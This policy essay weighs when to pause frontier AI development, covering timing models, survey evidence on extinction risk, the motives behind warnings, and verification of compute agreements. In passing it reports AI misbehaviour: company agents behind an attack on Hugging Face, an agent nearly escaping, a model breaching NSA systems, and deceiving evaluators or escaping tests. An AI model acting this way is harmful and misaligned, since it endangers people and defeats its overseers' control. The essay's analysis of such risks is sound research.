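Gan's example begins when AI can fully automate programming and ends when it dominates top experts at virtually every cognitive task. He takes most of the important judgments from the AI Futures Project. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of losing control. The leading country can delay for 12 months before a rival catches up, so it has 30 months in total. Without any safety research, the danger from having the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling, and safety research would have to halve it nearly six times to bring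 it down to the ceiling. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if the company devotes all its computing power to safety, so the work needs about 17 of the 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can both keep the danger under the ceiling and finish before a rival catches up.

One policy comes fairly close to that minimum. The company spends the first year entirely on safety research, then follows its original development schedule a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so development work that would have needed half of the company's computing power now needs an eighth, and the rest can go to safety research. This works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes, and at 69% it leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. The company would have no computing power left for customers until it finished. If the safety-only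 period were 7.5 months instead, and safety research were as productive as Gan assumes, customers would lose only about 4% of the value of five years of service.

These numbers follow from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and Gan says they are not estimates. He also assumes that companies obey the rule and that the rival's lead time stays fixed. The result depends most on whether early safety research stays useful. In a version where half of the knowledge it produces stops applying as models improve, even research as productive as he assumes would be too weak for the plan.

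### Pausing now or pausing later

Many people accept that AI development should pause at some point but say that the time hasn't come. Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, collected their reasons in 2026, shortly before the Hugging Face attack, and answered them. Some said that a pause should come at the last possible moment, because researchers would then have the most capable AI to help with safety. Others thought that a pause could be used only once, or feared a public backlash if development stopped and no danger appeared. The rest said that models weren't dangerous yet.

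Grace's main reply is that nobody can stop AI development at a precise moment, because stopping takes time and AI would keep improving while governments and companies tried. Some models already seemed somewhat dangerous to her, and she thought it would be very late to begin by the time everyone was confident of the danger. An emergency order can block a release within hours, but stopping development in several countries and checking that it had stopped would take much longer.

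She also doubts that pausing now would use up the chance to pause later. Many people don't support a pause because they think it is impossible. A first pause would prove them wrong and leave in place the systems needed for a second. She thinks the public dislikes AI but feels powerless, so a visible success would encourage people to ask for more.

The pandemic is a reason to be less sure that a first pause would make later ones easier. Governments learned how to impose lockdowns in 2020, but many people came to resent them, and it isn't obvious that a second round would be easier. The effect of a first pause would probably depend on whether people thought it had achieved anything. Companies could also move work abroad or satisfy inspectors with paperwork.

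Whether pausing now reduces the ability to pause later depends on who pauses. A country that pauses alone gives up some of its lead, which it then can't use for a later pause. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its rival would need about a year to catch up if the frontier stood still. If all the leading countries pause together, none loses its lead. Their ability to pause again then depends on political goodwill, which a successful pause might increase.

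The strongest reason to wait is the argument about better research tools. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (Dickens, 2026) replies to it more directly than Grace does. An AI that can speed up safety research can also speed up the development of stronger AI, probably by more. If one person with a good model in a garage could do the work of a team of PhDs, inspectors would find it much harder to catch secret research. Human-level AI would also be worth so much money that companies would fight a pause, and it might change society so completely that plans made in 2026 no longer worked. Dickens acknowledges a major counterargument, which is that if AI starts taking people's jobs, the public may demand a pause strongly enough to defeat the companies.

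*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Nick Bostrom, 2026) makes a more formal case for going fast and then stopping briefly. Bostrom thinks humanity is more like a patient with severe heart disease who needs a dangerous operation, and he rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and Russian roulette. The patient might wait for a better surgeon but may die in the meantime. About 170,000 people die every day.

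His calculation counts only people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the only alternative were never to build it, launching at once would increase their life expectancy as long as the risk of annihilation was below 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 40 years or so. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the risk would have to be below 33%.

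People can also launch later, after more safety work. The table gives some of Bostrom's best waiting times, without any discount for benefits that lie further in the future:

| Fall in risk per year of safety work | Risk at the start: 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

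The percentages in the first column are relative, so a year of work that cuts the risk by 10% takes it from 20% to 18%. That raises the chance of success from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of one fortieth. In the model, about a fortieth of people die during that year, so the gain and the loss nearly cancel and the best wait is short. If the risk starts at 50%, the same year of work raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, a relative gain of one tenth, and waiting is clearly worthwhile.

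The death rate in this calculation is too high for short waits. It assumes that people with 40 years left on average have a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, but most deaths come late in life. The 170,000 deaths a day are about 0.8% of humanity a year, roughly a third of the model's rate. With the lower rate, the eight-month wait would become several years.

Bostrom then supposes that safety research goes fastest once researchers have the finished system to study but have not yet released it. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, at 25% a year for the next year, and slowly after that. The best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is often to reach that stage quickly and then pause for a few months to a little over a year, or for several years if the risk is very high.

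Bostrom tells readers not to fixate on the numbers, warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, and says that an overall judgment would have to include other considerations. The largest is the interests of future generations, which he leaves for later work but which could reverse his conclusion. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he calculated that, for a utilitarian who counts everyone who might ever live, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

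The plan also relies on the finished system being reasonably safe while its developers study it. In Bostrom's basic model, the catastrophe happens at launch, though he also considers a version in which the months before launch are more dangerous, which shortens the pause. Gan treats merely running a powerful model as dangerous. In his example, three quarters of the risk falls in the last three months of development, and a pause that starts very late adds more danger than it removes. If safety research is equally productive throughout, a year-long pause works best at the very beginning, where it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. The beginning remains best even if stronger models make safety research three times as productive. The best start moves to the tenth month only if half of the early knowledge also goes out of date, and the later pause then leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe,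 compared with 30% for the early one.

That comparison suggests that people who want to pause later would gain fairly little from choosing the best moment and could lose a lot by missing it. It doesn't show that a pause should begin today, since Gan counts months from the point when AI has automated programming. Suppose a government needs six months to stop development and wants it to stop in month 15, just before the most dangerous stretch. It has to give the order in month 9, when a pause will look least necessary, about four months before the risk passes Gan's ceiling.

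So the option to pause later exists only if someone creates it beforehand. That was Christiano's reason for slowing down now, and Anthropic accepts part of it. *The architecture of a pause* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a June 2026 statement in which the company said it would be good for the world "to have the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, and promised to help build ways of checking that others had stopped. Those checks would be as useful to someone who agrees with Bostrom about timing as they would be to Grace.

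### Choosing the best worst case

All of these calculations need a probability of disaster, but some people argue that governments should act without one. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that estimates of extinction risk were too unreliable to guide policy. In his reply, *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) points out that governments already regulate for climate change and pandemics without exact odds. When a new technology might cause a catastrophe of unknown likelihood, he recommends maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He therefore prefers regulation to a wait-and-see policy, and he supported SB 1047.

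In the two-period example, the worst result of scaling up is −100 and the worst result of never scaling up is 0, so maximin forbids scaling up. It would do so even if the chance of danger were one in a billion, however large the gains.

It also gives no clear answer when every option could end terribly. A world that never builds superintelligence might die out in a pandemic or nuclear war that AI would have helped to prevent. Bostrom reverses a slogan of the campaign against superintelligence, writing that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since everyone alive will otherwise die of something. A strict global ban could require so much surveillance that it led to permanent tyranny. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the same objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle in general, arguing that because every choice carries risks, a rule against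 taking risks forbids them all, including inaction.

Maximin has another problem with modest measures like SB 1047. Suppose safety plans and audits cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 5%. That would be an enormous achievement, but maximin would rank having the law and not having it equally, because extinction would be the worst possible outcome either way. Tokson says regulation is justified if it "reduces a meaningful catastrophic risk", which is sensible, but that argument depends on at least rough probabilities.

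John Rawls, the philosopher who made maximin famous, thought it suitable only in unusual situations that meet three conditions. The people choosing have little basis for judging probabilities, they care little about gaining more than the safest option guarantees, and the other options have possible outcomes they could hardly accept. The first condition roughly fits AI. A healthy 30-year-old with a comfortable life might meet the second, but someone dying of cancer probably wouldn't. And if the safest option's worst outcome includes a pandemic that AI could have stopped, that outcome is hard to accept too.

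A weaker form of precaution survives these objections. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that the precautionary principle and the human right to life already give states a duty under international law to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Other lawyers dispute the principle's meaning and status. Under the version used in the paper, states should not postpone preventive measures for lack of full scientific certainty if the delay could have irreversible consequences. This rules out waiting for proof, but a government still needs a measure that would help prevent the harm.

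## How much weight the warnings themselves carry

Most legislators cannot judge for themselves whether a frontier model might escape control, and companies keep much of the evidence private, so legislators have to rely partly on other people's word. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before 2030. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher still at the company, agreed and put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%.

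Many people wondered what the companies stood to gain by warning about AI risk. If the warnings have another explanation, such as a wish to sell products, they are poor evidence that action is urgent.

### What a motive does to a warning

A warning is evidence to the extent that the speaker would be more likely to give it if the danger were real than if it were not. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is seriously dangerous. She hears a warning from an expert who would give it 90% of the time if the danger were real and 30% of the time if it were not. Her estimate should rise to 25%. If the expert profits from alarm and would give the warning 80% of the time even if the danger were not real, her estimate should rise only to about 11%. If he would be equally likely to give the warning either way, it should stay at 10%.

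So a speaker's motive can at most give us reason to disregard a warning, not to think the danger less likely than we did before hearing it.

People who risk something by speaking out deserve more trust. Kokotajlo risked $2 million in equity when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it. That is good evidence that he was sincere, though sincere people are often wrong. Agreement among ten colleagues who discuss AI risk every day is weaker evidence than agreement among ten strangers who reached the same view separately.

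### Marketing, distraction, capture and China

In October 2026 Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, called the cynics' explanations "clearly false" on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

Several prominent people warned about AI when they had no AI product to sell. This is evidence against the theory that the warnings are marketing, meant to make companies' products seem more capable by advertising their danger. Amodei was discussing the destruction of humanity by superintelligence in 2013, when he had no job in technology. Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival ten months before he started OpenAI. Bengio began warning about the danger in 2023 without belonging to a major AI company, and Hinton left Google that year to warn about it too.

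That shows the companies didn't invent the danger to sell chatbots, but it is weaker evidence that sales don't influence their warnings now. People who expected AI to become overwhelmingly powerful were the most likely to start AI companies, so the founders would probably hold that belief whether or not it was true, and it also helps them raise money. On the other hand, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September, which would be an expensive step to take just for publicity.

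Other cynics say that talk of extinction distracts people from harms such as plagiarism or data centres' use of water. Hoes and Gilardi tested this on the public and found no such effect. The companies have also drawn attention. Casar and Sanders now want to outlaw superintelligence, which is not a result the companies would want from a publicity campaign.

Alexander says the most popular explanation is regulatory capture, in which frightened governments let only a few well-connected companies build AI. If that were right, those companies would support rules that shut out small rivals and resist rules that bind themselves. Anthropic's support for SB 53 doesn't fit, because that law falls mainly on the largest developers. OpenAI's record fits better. It opposed SB 1047, and Belshaw's *AIs and alignment with human values* quotes a writer who accuses the company of lobbying for less regulation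 while publicly asking for more.

Capture doesn't require bad faith, since even a sincere company could end up with rules that mainly protect itself. If the leading companies agreed to slow down, as Amodei proposes, they could save money and keep their lead. According to *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, a Bloomberg editorial that ran in The Korea Times, the industry had asked for exemptions from competition law before it signed the White House accord. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, complained in a discussion of *AI regulation is unsafe* that advocates of regulation had thought too little about how capture might make a catastrophe more likely. The best protection against capture is to check who would write and enforce the rules.

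TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reported that the Chinese government called the September appeals "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". If rivalry with China motivated the appeals, American companies should be asking for limits on China and none on themselves. Amodei does want to stay ahead of China, and he wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world. But his plan would slow American companies first, and Trump rejects a slowdown because he thinks China would catch up. Rivalry also doesn't explain a result in AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its surveys of AI researchers. In 2023, researchers with first degrees from Asia gave higher estimates of extinction risk than the others did.

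### People who gain from reassurance

People who say there is no hurry have interests too. Huang sells AI chips. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, isn't worried, but he runs a $3 billion AI company, as Alexander points out. Trump has tied his reputation to winning the AI race with China.

These motives don't show that the reassurances are false. Matthew Barnett co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, but only after he predicted in 2023 that public concern would rise with AI's abilities. Amodei's warnings also came before Anthropic existed.

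Safety organisations also depend on concern about AI for donations and jobs. Palisade Research, a non-profit, recently published interviews with twelve current and former employees of AI companies. One of them, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits they are not representative.

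People without a large financial interest also disagree, with Hinton and Bengio on one side and Hanson and Narayanan on the other.

### Sincere people in an echo chamber

Alexander's evidence is weaker against a critic who grants that the warnings are sincere. In *Some of All Fears*, Sharp (2026) describes AI leaders as zealous ideologues with little experience outside San Francisco's technology industry. He thinks they treat every incident as proof of what they already feared, and that nobody should defer to them merely because they build the technology.

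If Sharp is right, people with weaker ties to the companies should be less alarmed, and to some extent they are. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the staff of frontier companies, but 20 of the 25 researchers called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) wrote about that risk in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, and they include professors at Oxford and Berkeley as well as people from OpenAI and Anthropic.

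Alexander says experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. His examples include people who quit over the danger, but employees who leave unworried seldom make the news, so a broad survey is a better test of his claim.

### What 1,580 researchers answered

In December 2024 AI Impacts emailed survey invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. It published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. About 10% of those invited replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article.

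The main question asked how likely it was that future progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The main question set no date, and people could survive some of the outcomes it covered.

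The median was 5% in 2023, so it doubled in about a year. The mean rose much less. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% for 2023. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues for a pause, so readers have the same reason to be careful with her as with the companies. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported criticism of the 2023 survey. Worried researchers may be more likely to reply, and that kind of selection can greatly affect the results. For example, people who came to a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a median of around 50% before it began.

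To guard against this in 2023, AI Impacts sent an invitation that described the survey as being about the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. Of the people who answered a first question, 95% reached the end. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as the whole group, which an echo chamber can't easily explain. But because these respondents had hardly considered the subject, their guesses aren't expert knowledge either, and AI Impacts itself advises readers to treat the numbers as rough estimates.

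The answers also depend on the wording. The median date by which machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but it was 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation. Nobody has a good explanation for the 56-year gap. But even if every researcher who didn't reply thought the risk was zero, about 760 published AI researchers put it at 10% or more.

The Bloomberg editorial says that extinction is far from an expert consensus, citing the International AI Safety Report among others. This is true, but there is also no consensus that the risk is negligible. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a post that Mechanize sponsored, notes that a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more, and concludes that they can't agree on anything. One of his readers replied that a 2% or a 17% chance of extinction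 would call for much the same policy, because both are far too high. Another pointed out that some researchers may have given low estimates because they expect governments to step in, in which case those estimates are no argument against stepping in.

None of this directly concerns urgency, on which the researchers were divided. When asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. But 72% wanted more safety research. More researchers were seriously concerned about false information (83%) than about powerful AI with badly set goals (46%).

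Another survey asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, and only 3% named existential risk. Its authors complained that a few powerful people drown out researchers' wide range of views, Tech Brew (2025) reported. But only 4% of the people they invited replied, and someone who worries most about disinformation could still give extinction a 10% chance.

Opinion may have changed since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Because the surveys differ, the rise from 34% is only suggestive. But if the rise is roughly right, Sharp's explanation is harder to defend than it was in 2024.

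### The record of dated claims

Some famous warnings were wrong. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a predecessor of ChatGPT, because it feared people would use the model for spam and fake news. It released the full version that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Sharp also mentions Amodei's 2025 warning that AI could raise unemployment to 20%, but he allowed up to five years, so it hasn't been proven wrong yet.

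AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September. Only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The other four overestimated how quickly AI would advance. Hinton, for example, thought AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, and Musk thought it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site selects the most prominent predictions, which are probably not the most careful ones.

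Todd checked a wider range of forecasters against 18 months of progress and found that most had expected too little. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, as did Todd himself. Only the heads of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and a forecaster would have done well by assuming that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months. The Forecasting Research Institute also concluded in 2026 that its median expert was probably underestimating progress substantially.

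The two records are compatible. A prediction that comes true a year late counts as a miss on a scorecard but is still useful to someone planning a four-year law. For example, the AI Futures Project found that progress in 2025 on the measurable predictions in *AI 2027* ran at roughly two thirds of the scenario's pace. The project's new forecast, from November 2026, is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All"; *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists it among its references.

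Reassurances that gave a timeline for AI progress have held up less well. Hanson's estimate of "at least a century" already looks doubtful, and the Brookings claim that agents were nowhere near doing AI research held up for little more than a year. Between 2016 and 2024, the median date that researchers in the AI Impacts surveys gave for machines that can do every task moved 19 years earlier.

But this record is about what AI can do, so it doesn't show who is right about extinction, which no one could confirm afterwards. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that such claims aren't falsifiable, according to Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. How far she is right depends on how high the estimate is, because a safe period is stronger evidence against a higher one. Christiano gave a 4% chance of catastrophic loss of control within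 a year. After a safe year, someone evenly split between his estimate and zero should lower their confidence in his only from 50% to 49%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the chance of extinction at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). By the same reasoning, three safe years under those conditions should lower confidence in his estimate from 50% to 23%.

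People can also check the steps toward a catastrophe before one happens. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Scripps News that a clever enough AI could trick a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. The same article quotes Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon professor with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, who thinks an attempt to make one would more likely fail because so many stages have to go right in the right order. Biologists can study how hard it is to make such a virus.

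### What false alarms cost

Hanson's worry that early alarms will make people ignore later ones has some support from outside AI. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where more of the recent warnings had been false. In AI, the alarm over GPT-2 has had a similar effect on at least one commentator, since Sharp was still citing it in arguing against Amodei seven years later.

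Ord thinks naming a single year is especially risky. If the year passes without the predicted event, people dismiss the forecaster and perhaps everyone who shares the concern. He expects some of this in 2027, because many people heard that *AI 2027* was a firm prediction, though it was meant as one important possibility. He advises people who work on AI risk to be less willing to say things that would discredit them if AI took much longer.

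Some warnings, however, look like false alarms because people acted on them. Before 2000, engineers warned that computers would fail at the new year, and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Little went wrong, and many people decided there had never been a problem. If a slowdown in AI development in 2027 prevented a disaster, it would probably look unnecessary too.

So far polls show little sign that the public is tired of the warnings. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and it was still 50% in 2025, after two years of talk about extinction. In October 2025, 53% of Americans told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The same month, Gallup found that 80% wanted rules for AI safety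 and data security even if they slowed AI development, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*.

Pew's question covers every kind of concern about AI, and the other two polls each cover only one date, so they could have missed fatigue about extinction warnings. Fatigue might also mean that people still believe in the danger but do nothing about it. In the YouGov poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, and SmarterArticles describes readers who hear that AI may kill everyone and open a chatbot within the hour. If 2027 passes quietly, pollsters could check for fatigue by asking the 2025 questions again.

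## Which steps, if any, are urgent now

Some of the best support for the claim that nobody has a useful step to recommend comes from people who think the stakes are enormous. In 2021, Karnofsky's *Call to Vigilance* ended a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. He did not close with a call to action because, he said, there were too many open questions about which actions would help and which would do harm. He asked readers to take whatever steps seemed robustly good and otherwise to prepare for later, for example by learning about AI, moving into a relevant career or filling in a form so he could find them when a suitable job came up.

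By February 2023 he had found more to recommend. Chartable's *Cold Takes Audio*, a list of his recorded essays, shows that he had published advice by then on what AI companies could do immediately, which jobs would help and what to tell other people. His hesitation in 2021 is good evidence that useful steps were hard to find then, but weak evidence that they still are in 2026.

Looking for a useful step can be urgent even when nobody knows of one yet. Suppose it takes two years to find a good step and three more to carry it out. People who start looking in 2027 will finish in 2032, and each year they put off the search delays the result by a year. They also learn little by waiting, because people mostly find useful steps by looking for them. The exception is a step that depends on AI nobody has built yet, which is why Amodei thinks extra time would have achieved little in 2023. But a search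 takes few resources, and even Hanson made an exception for it.

By 2026, people who had looked for such steps had found many. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether slowing AI down would do more good than harm, so they looked for steps worth taking either way. Each had to target only development that could cause serious, irreversible harm, leave the spread of existing AI alone, and cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated AI research proved harmless. It also had to avoid penalising cautious companies and countries or creating a regulator that others could easily misuse. They found 23 steps that met these conditions.

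Their list answers the claim that no specific step exists, but a cheap and useful step may work just as well if people start it in 2029. The table compares eight candidate steps on four questions. One is whether the step can be undone, because people can reasonably act on weaker evidence if it can. The answers are rough judgements.

| Step | Would it reduce long-term risk? | Loss from starting two years later | Lead time | Can people undo it? |
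|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and whistleblower protection | Indirectly, by exposing trouble sooner | Nobody can fully reconstruct the missing records | Months for a company, about two years for a law | Easily |
| Protecting model weights | Yes, where theft would start or worsen a race | Nobody can take back a stolen model | Many years against the most capable states | Yes |
| Outside evaluators inside companies | Only if someone acts on what they find | Moderate | Weeks to months | Easily |
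| Technical staff in government | Indirectly, since most other steps need them | Large if a crisis comes first | One to three years | Yes |
| Verification research | Only if it leads to an agreement or a better law | Large on most forecasts | Up to five years for some equipment | Yes |
| Alignment research | Probably, by an unknown amount | Large for work that goes in stages | Years | Funding yes, published methods no |
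| Cyber and biological defences | Yes for misuse, less for loss of control | Moderate on any forecast | Days for a software fix, years for a vaccine | Mostly |
| Pause or prohibition of superintelligence | Greatly if it held | Very large or very small, depending on the forecast | Hours for one release, years for a treaty | The law yes, a lost lead perhaps not |

### The less disputed candidates

Incident reporting should appeal to people who want to wait for evidence, because outsiders learn from incidents only if companies disclose them. Fist and Khan describe the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026 that would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, even one involving a model that only their own staff used. The deadline would have helped less than it seems in the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was slow to realise that its own agents were responsible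 and couldn't have reported their involvement before then.

Staff may notice sooner. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, though nobody knows how well they would work, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, takes the opposing view that the law already covers fraud, hacking and theft and needs only narrow amendments. That approach suits crimes that have already happened, but it is less useful when an agent almost escapes, which investigators would want to know about even though it may break no law.

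Protecting model weights is more urgent because theft is permanent and good protection takes a long time to build. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that security good enough to keep out the most capable states could take many years. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing American models, which would give it fuller access to them than the American government has. The best-known public accusation, however, is of distillation, which better protection for weights would not stop. In September three American agencies accused six Chinese firms of training their own models on the output of American ones, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

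Outside evaluators could start within weeks if companies gave them access. Under Amodei's proposal, they would have the same access as employees while a model was still in training, and checkpoints would apply once the model showed specified dangerous abilities. China has no equivalent, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. Its official guidance lists self-improvement, deception of evaluators and escape from test environments as risks, but its binding rules mainly cover companies that offer AI to the public and do not give any outsider an ongoing presence inside a laboratory.

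Companies have usually let evaluators only question a model and read its answers, partly to protect company secrets. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined that went further. Each side inspected the code, ran it on data the other could not see, and received only the result. The bigger weakness is that access reduces the risk only if a company, regulator or court will act on bad news. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra although its outside testers could not vouch for it.

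That is one reason for governments to hire technical staff. Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech* reported that by May 2026 CAISI, the American government's main AI agency, had carried out about 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. It had not said which models it tested. People who distrust regulators can reasonably worry that such an agency would grow beyond its purpose. But the government has already used emergency powers on AI, and a small staff who understand frontier models would make hasty orders less likely to be foolish. An official who starts in 2029 will also have missed two years of watching how models change.

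Some of the people most worried about AI criticize alignment research, as do some of the least worried. Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to ban superintelligence. In Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, he argues that AI's abilities are growing much faster than anyone's understanding of them, and cites Amodei's remark that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside a model. That is a reason not to rely on alignment research arriving in time, but hardly a reason to fund less of it. The urgent parts are work that has to happen in stages and tests of automated researchers. Funders can stop paying at any time, but they can't withdraw a published method that turns out to speed up the industry, as learning from human preferences probably did.

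Stronger defences have the widest support. Raus, who opposes a ban, wants businesses and individuals to have the latest tools against AI attacks. The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that national strategy had to shift from expanding what models can do to strengthening defences, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. A faster way to make vaccines would save lives in a natural pandemic even if AI never helped anyone build a virus. Work on cyber defence may already be late. Miotti quotes General Joshua Rudd, the head of the National Security Agency, as saying that Anthropic's Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Defences would help least against AI that can beat any defender, which is what people who fear loss of control worry about most.

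### Verification research

Verification means checking that another party is keeping an agreement. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) applies this to claims about training runs, safety tests and computing power. The 1963 nuclear test ban shows why the available methods matter. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the air, in space and under water, where they could detect most explosions from a distance. Underground tests stayed legal because the three countries could not agree on inspections.

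Checking what a data centre computes is hard because most of its work looks similar from outside and its owner has good reasons to keep the details secret. One method starts with a declaration of everything the chips have done. A device records some of the data that passes between the chips. Inspectors then repeat a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both countries trust and compare the results with the recorded data. If they match, and the declared work accounts for nearly all of the chips' time, too little time is left for a forbidden training run.

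Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips, which provide 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can account for 97% of those hours, about 2.2 million are unaccounted for, equal to the output of 3,000 chips. A forbidden run that needed 10,000 chips for three months would take about 22 million chip-hours, but the country could hide only about 6.5 million in that time. If better algorithms cut the computation needed to a quarter, the country could hide the whole run. Inspectors therefore have to account for a larger share of chip-hours as algorithms improve.

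In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated how long several methods would take to develop.

| Method | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Almost none, if countries grant access |
| Inspectors recognise a chip's work from measurements such as its power use | Under 2 years, plus months or years to make the equipment |
| Engineers add secure processors to existing chips | 1 to 3 years |
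| Manufacturers build new chips with stronger security | 2 to 5 years, including the time to replace most older chips |
| Manufacturers build chips that can run models but not train them | At least 2 years, plus mass production, and it may prove impossible |
| Rival countries build a data centre they both trust | Construction time, plus perhaps years of joint work |

Later estimates are similar. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) judged that countries could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could within a few years if they made a serious effort. Nine months later, Harack still wrote that a complete system needed "a few years" of research, engineering and policymaking. The completion date will keep moving back until countries begin that serious effort.

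Some work has started. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot in which the company is fitting recording devices to a rack of Nvidia chips so that inspectors can check the chips' work by repeating it. Amodo makes this kind of hardware, so it has an interest in finding it promising. Another firm, Lucid Computing, lets a government-funded team attack its equipment and publish the results, including the failures. Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, describes the people involved as "a small group of engineers".

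If engineers need three years to fit secure processors, starting in January 2029 instead of January 2027 means they finish in January 2032 instead of January 2030. By the same method as for the four-year law, this delay raises the chance that powerful AI arrives before they finish from 30% to 43% on Metaculus's forecast, from 14% to 23% on Ord's and from 6% to 9% on that of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. The later programme would have to be about 22%, 12% or 3% better, respectively, to make up for the wait.

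Waiting might help a little. Scher and Thiergart note that some limits on connections between chips could stop working if training methods changed, so a team that started later would waste less effort on outdated designs. But engineers mostly learn whether a device is secure by building it and letting someone attack it. A two-year wait is hard to justify on all but the slowest forecast. Someone who expects superintelligence within about 18 months should reach a different conclusion, because nearly everything in the table except inspectors, cameras and whistleblowers would come too late.

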